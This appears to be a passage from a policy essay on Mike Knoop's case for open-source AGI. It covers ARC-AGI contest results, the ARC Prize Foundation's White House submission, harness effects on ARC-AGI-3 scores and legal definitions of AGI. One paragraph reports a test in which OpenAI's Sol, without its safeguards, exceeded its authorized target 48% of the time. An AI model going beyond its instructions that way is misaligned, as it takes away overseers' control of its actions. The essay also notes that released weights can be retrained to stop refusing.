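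Nguyen and Trinh started with the model that had won in 2025. NVARC, a team from Nvidia, had built it on a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba and published the result. The winning model averaged 28.96% on the 120 hidden tasks used for the contest's public leaderboard. More training on real ARC tasks and better use of the four processors raised the average to 33.06%. They also generated 95,993 practice puzzles from 12,000 rules, but no version of the model trained on those puzzles did better.

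Then they switched to two newer Alibaba models. The first, Qwen3.8-27B, went from 26.81% to 44.03%. Most of that gain came from changes in how they ran the model, such as having it write a program after each answer and checking the program against the examples. The second, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, was too big to run well on the contest hardware, so they removed about 40% of its specialized sub-networks, and it then scored 56.67%.

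So the open-source rule worked as Knoop intended, in that two people without a large lab's backing could start from the previous year's record. But the newer models contributed much more to their progress than the winning solution did.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that also used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, together with OpenAI's Codex agent software, and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several agents write and test programs that might solve a puzzle, and another agent inspects and revises the results. Frieder attributed the score to many design, inference and training choices, not to any single component.

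Other entrants did not use a large company's model, and their work is the closest to what Knoop hoped for. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which won the 2025 paper prize, has 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger used no neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for a small fraction of a cent each, and combined with NVARC's model it scored 31.53% in the contest. Case and Danger hope that systems like theirs, which people can read and run on ordinary computers, could help fight the concentration of power in AI. In 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. These results are impressive for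 such small systems but far below 85%.

The evidence only partly supports Knoop's claim that AI is idea-constrained. In 2024 he thought reaching 85% would take a new idea, most likely from an outsider. By December 2025 he had changed his mind about the score, writing for ARC Prize that closing the remaining accuracy gap was mainly a matter of engineering, while closing the efficiency gap still required new ideas. Frieder's list of many small improvements fits that later view. Knoop was also right in 2024 about the general form of a solution, a neural network that proposes programs and then checks them. He was less confident that LLMs in their current form would be part of it and expected them to be one component at most, but in Frieder's system, agents built on an LLM do most of the solving.

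The results also complicate Knoop's argument about concentration. Entrants like Frieder no longer need access to a closed lab, but they depend on a large company to keep giving its models away, and it could stop. They also can't work out how to train the next model just from having a copy of Alibaba's, so his complaint about unpublished research applies here too.

### Is it safe to give AGI away?

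Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that guardrails fail once AGI is widely released. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and shut the model down. Once other people have the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), they can retrain it to stop refusing, and nobody can recall the copies.

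How far this counts against Knoop depends on what he wants to make open. He has clearly defended publishing research, for example when he complained about the GPT-4 and Gemini papers. The contest goes further by requiring winners to release a working system, including any weights others need to reproduce it. So far those systems have been puzzle solvers, and publishing them carries little obvious risk, unlike open-sourcing a finished AGI. Knoop called himself a proponent of "open source AGI progress", and ARC Prize says on its 2026 competition page that open-sourcing solutions serves the goal of "ensuring AGI benefits all of humanity". Both statements suggest support for releasing a finished AGI to everyone, though neither quite commits him to it.

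Knoop came closest to answering the safety objection when he discussed regulation with Sequoia Capital. He said he supported open progress partly because of his wait-and-see approach. Openness would help people see what a system can do, since independent researchers can examine a published system without a company's permission. But it also makes reacting harder. Knoop wanted society to be able to reject certain uses of AGI, and that decision is very difficult to enforce once the code is in the public domain.

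Knoop could reasonably answer that leaving AGI to a few companies is also dangerous, and that other people would soon rediscover a secret method. Secrecy would then give regulators some extra time at best, but Knoop was counting on there being time to react.

His definition of AGI makes the problem worse. Publishing the research behind today's frontier models is very different in practice from releasing the models, because someone who knows exactly how to build one still needs an enormous amount of computing power to train it. An efficient AGI might not need that much, which is also why SB 1047's compute threshold could have missed it. CompressARC, which took third place in the 2025 paper awards, is a tiny example. It starts each puzzle with random weights, trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on a single gaming graphics card, and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1. It has no trained model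 to withhold, so publishing the method gave away the whole system. If AGI worked like that, Knoop could not defend publishing the research without also defending the release of AGI to everyone.

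## The White House submission and benchmarks as a guide for regulators

Knoop proposes that officials use tests built on an agreed definition of AGI to measure how far off it is, instead of making rules early. The ARC Prize Foundation submitted part of this idea to the US government in March 2025. Its tests have also produced two years of scores for commercial models, enough to see how well the tests would have served officials who relied on them.

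### What the Foundation asked for

The White House invited the public to suggest ideas for an AI Action Plan. ARC Prize (2025) responded on 12 March with a submission signed by Lauren Wagner, not by Knoop or Chollet. It recommended that the United States lead on global AI standards, set up a federal hub for benchmarking and support independent organizations that build tests.

The argument about standards was mostly about China. Countries often copy the criteria of international standards bodies into their laws and purchasing rules. The Foundation warned that a benchmarking system led by China could put American firms at a disadvantage, and it wanted the United States to base its work in those bodies on American benchmarks.

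The hub would be part of an existing agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It would coordinate testing across government, maintain a set of benchmarks for security and economic priorities, and report to Congress and federal agencies on what AI systems can do. ARC Prize's shorter summary, *Benchmarks Matter*, added that these reports should give officials empirical data on which to base their decisions. That is close to what Knoop wanted when he opposed SB 1047, but the Foundation did not ask the government to hold off on regulation.

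The Foundation argued that autonomy keeps independent evaluators' tests credible. It suggested partnerships like those the government already uses to fund research, and would itself have been an obvious candidate for one.

The submission describes efficient learning of new skills as "the essence of intelligence", but it uses the term AGI only in the names of the Foundation's tests and proposes no legal definition of it. It recommends that the government use a variety of benchmarks, some to measure real-world capabilities and others to measure the ability to generalize. ARC would be one of several benchmarks, which is a better and more modest proposal than Knoop's interviews suggest.

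The Foundation wanted benchmarks both to measure progress and to focus researchers' efforts. These aims can conflict, because a test that everyone is trying to beat becomes a less reliable measure. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a likely case. While solving an ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's numbering of colors, although the prompt had neither mentioned ARC nor supplied the numbering. The Foundation concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data, and believed that frontier labs had trained, on purpose or by accident, on enough similar puzzles to weaken its first two tests.

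### How much of it reached the Action Plan

The White House published the plan in July 2025. On 29 July, ARC Prize (2025) announced that all three recommendations "made it into the final plan". Some of the passages it cited support this claim more strongly than others.

The plan partly matches the proposal for a hub. It assigns much of the hub's intended work on evaluations, but spreads it across NIST, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. On standards, the plan calls for using America's position in international bodies to "counter authoritarian influence". The Foundation had the same aim, but the passage it quoted does not mention benchmarks as the means.

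The match is weakest for independent evaluators. The Foundation's statement has a heading about an "evaluations ecosystem", but the text under it is about the federal hub and quotes nothing from the plan about independent organizations. The statement also welcomes the plan's support for open source, on which the March submission made no recommendation, and quotes Knoop on the value of openness.

The plan also describes a different use for evaluations that doesn't require a definition of AGI. It presents them as a way to measure how reliably AI performs in regulated industries, and suggests that regulators explore using them when they apply existing law.

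None of this shows that the submission influenced the plan. The White House received more than 10,000 responses, and NIST was already working on AI evaluation.

### Two years of scores

The table follows commercial models through the three generations of the test.

| Date | Model | Test | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI o3-preview | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | Within a $10,000 computing limit |
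| | | | 87.5% | 172 times as much computing |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 (medium) | ARC-AGI-2 | 2.9% | Higher-compute version failed to answer most tasks |
| December 2025 | Best commercial model | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% | No tools; best of four models |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | Standard harness, $26,098 |
| | | | 99.9% | Provider's adapter, $18,817 |
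| By December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% | Standard harness |
| | | | 100% | Provider's adapter |

The o3-preview figures come from an announcement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. Chollet disclosed that OpenAI had trained the system on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. Four months later, a released version of o3 scored 2.9% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where ordinary people averaged 60%, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score in November, and Faisal gave both results in December.

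The March 2026 score needs the most explanation. The launch post, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), put it this way: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." But the human figure is not an average. It means that people can solve every game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of its ten testers finished it. The AI figure also depends on how many moves the system took. For each level a system completes, the formula is roughly:

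level score = (moves by a typical successful person ÷ moves by the AI)²

A system that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25% for the level, and the Foundation stops it once it has taken five times as many. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games under these rules, so the headline exaggerated the gap.

The gap was still enormous. Later levels count for more, but finishing only the easy first level of a five-level game at a human pace still earns about 6.7% of the points, so a model that scored 0.5% overall was failing almost completely.

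### Why the harness changes the result

At launch, the Foundation gave every model the same short instructions and no tools because it believed a future AGI would not need special preparation for a new task. It also had evidence that special preparation could produce misleading scores. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% unaided and 97.1% with a specially engineered harness, but on another game it scored 0% both ways.

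OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes a different complaint, that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

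OpenAI then turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted settings like these as fair if nobody had developed them for ARC, all customers could use them, and the tester reported the settings and cost.

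In September the Foundation tested Astra with the standard harness, which let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep, and with the adapter, which preserved its reasoning between moves and used compaction. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. Thinking harder before each move added little, so much of the gain seems to come from keeping a better record of the game.

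An official comparing companies should use scores from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7% and Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, scored 7.8%. Many news reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but Astra got that score with an adapter. The adapter score is more useful for judging what people could do with Astra, because it relies on features that any developer can turn on.

Even a score with a provider's adapter may understate what a model can do. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but it cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. A regulator worried about danger should therefore treat any benchmark score as a minimum estimate of a model's ability.

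### What the March score would have hidden

A regulator who read the March 2026 score as a sign that very capable AI was still far away would have seemed right only for a while. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%. Then, 162 days after the test's launch, Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9%.

The regulator would also have misjudged the models that already existed. In the same paper that reported the scores below 1%, the Foundation wrote that AI agents would transform software engineering "and eventually most of the economy". Sol scored 7.8% even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics.

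A low score did not indicate safe behavior either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models exceed their instructions when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. Sol also scored much lower than Astra on the test of unfamiliar games.

The Foundation intended the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard to help the public sense how close frontier models were to human-level general intelligence, so a regulator who used it to judge timing would have been following the Foundation's advice. The Foundation did not offer the benchmark as a safety test.

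Knoop's side can reply, with good reason, that the test registered each change. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, and when o3-preview reached 75.7%, Chollet said that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating. Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, called Astra "a meaningful step change". A regulator following the scores would have learned about both advances as they became public. Many older benchmarks could not have offered this, because models had already reached top scores on them.

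But Knoop's approach also requires regulators to have time to act after benchmark scores rise, and there was little warning before scores jumped. ARC-AGI-1 scores for OpenAI's GPT models rose by only five percentage points in four years before the jump. SB 1047 took more than seven months to go from introduction to veto, longer than scores on ARC-AGI-3 took to rise from under 1% to 99.9%.

### When would the test show AGI?

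After Astra's results, Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". He appears to have said nothing prominent since then about policy or whether Astra changed his view of language models. In December 2025, he had written for ARC Prize (2025) that AGI still needed new ideas. He also predicted that refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly improves its answer to a task, would improve AI reasoning further in 2026.

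His caution about Astra fits the Foundation's definition of AGI, which covers every skill a person can learn. Games on a colored grid test only a small sample of those skills. The AI researcher Toby Walsh likewise said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree* that ARC-AGI-3 measures a very specific part of AGI and that there may never be a single test for the whole. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found the result impressive but expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

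Still, ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. If this result is not enough, a regulator needs to know what result would be.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) had defined the arrival of AGI as the point when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. Researchers can use this definition because each failed attempt to devise such a task teaches them something. But it would be a poor legal trigger, because the result depends on how hard people have looked for those tasks.

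ARC-AGI-4, which the Foundation plans to launch in early 2027, may not help with this. Faisal reports that it will require systems to create genuinely new ideas. If ordinary people also find that hard, a model could fail the test without being less capable than they are. Knoop's benchmarks are much better at showing progress than the know-it-when-you-see-it attitude he criticized, but officials still cannot use them to tell when AGI has arrived.

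### Which definition does a law need?

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft shows the risk of making legal rights depend on the word AGI. Under the original terms, OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's license excluded AGI. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to declare that it had reached it. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as a system capable of earning about $100 billion in profits. That definition was precise, but it measured commercial success, which a generally intelligent system might not achieve.

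In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. StudioMeyer reported that by September 2026 Brockman was telling reporters that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and had become "a mission concept or spiritual concept".

At the same briefing, Brockman said he thought Astra was AGI but left users to decide for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later, Huang announced that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had doubted that Astra proved AGI, called Huang's post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. If a law imposed duties on "AGI" without defining it, a company could advertise that it had achieved AGI while denying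 this to the regulator.

For serious misuse, lawmakers can avoid the term "AGI" and rely on a test for each danger, such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons. In its submission, the Foundation proposed working groups on specific subjects, including cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The economic definition is more relevant to job loss. An employer deciding whether to replace someone cares about the quality and price of the work, not how many examples the system needed in training. ARC scores may be a poor guide here. The Next Web reported that Astra scored 61 on the research firm Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as the model it replaced, and did worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic importance. Tech Trenches, however, noted a rise from 13.3 to 41.4 on AutomationBench.

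OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work, according to EconoTimes. That left open whether the model met OpenAI's economic standard for AGI.

The skill-acquisition definition is more useful for anticipating abilities that nobody has tested yet. A regulator's list of dangerous skills covers only those the regulator thought of, and a system that learns quickly may pick up others after release. A jump in ARC scores would be a good reason to test a model more widely and more often. The Foundation argues that its first two benchmarks signaled the arrival of reasoning models and then coding agents. That is its own interpretation of a short history. It still gives officials some reason to take a sudden rise seriously, but they should not take a low score as reassurance.
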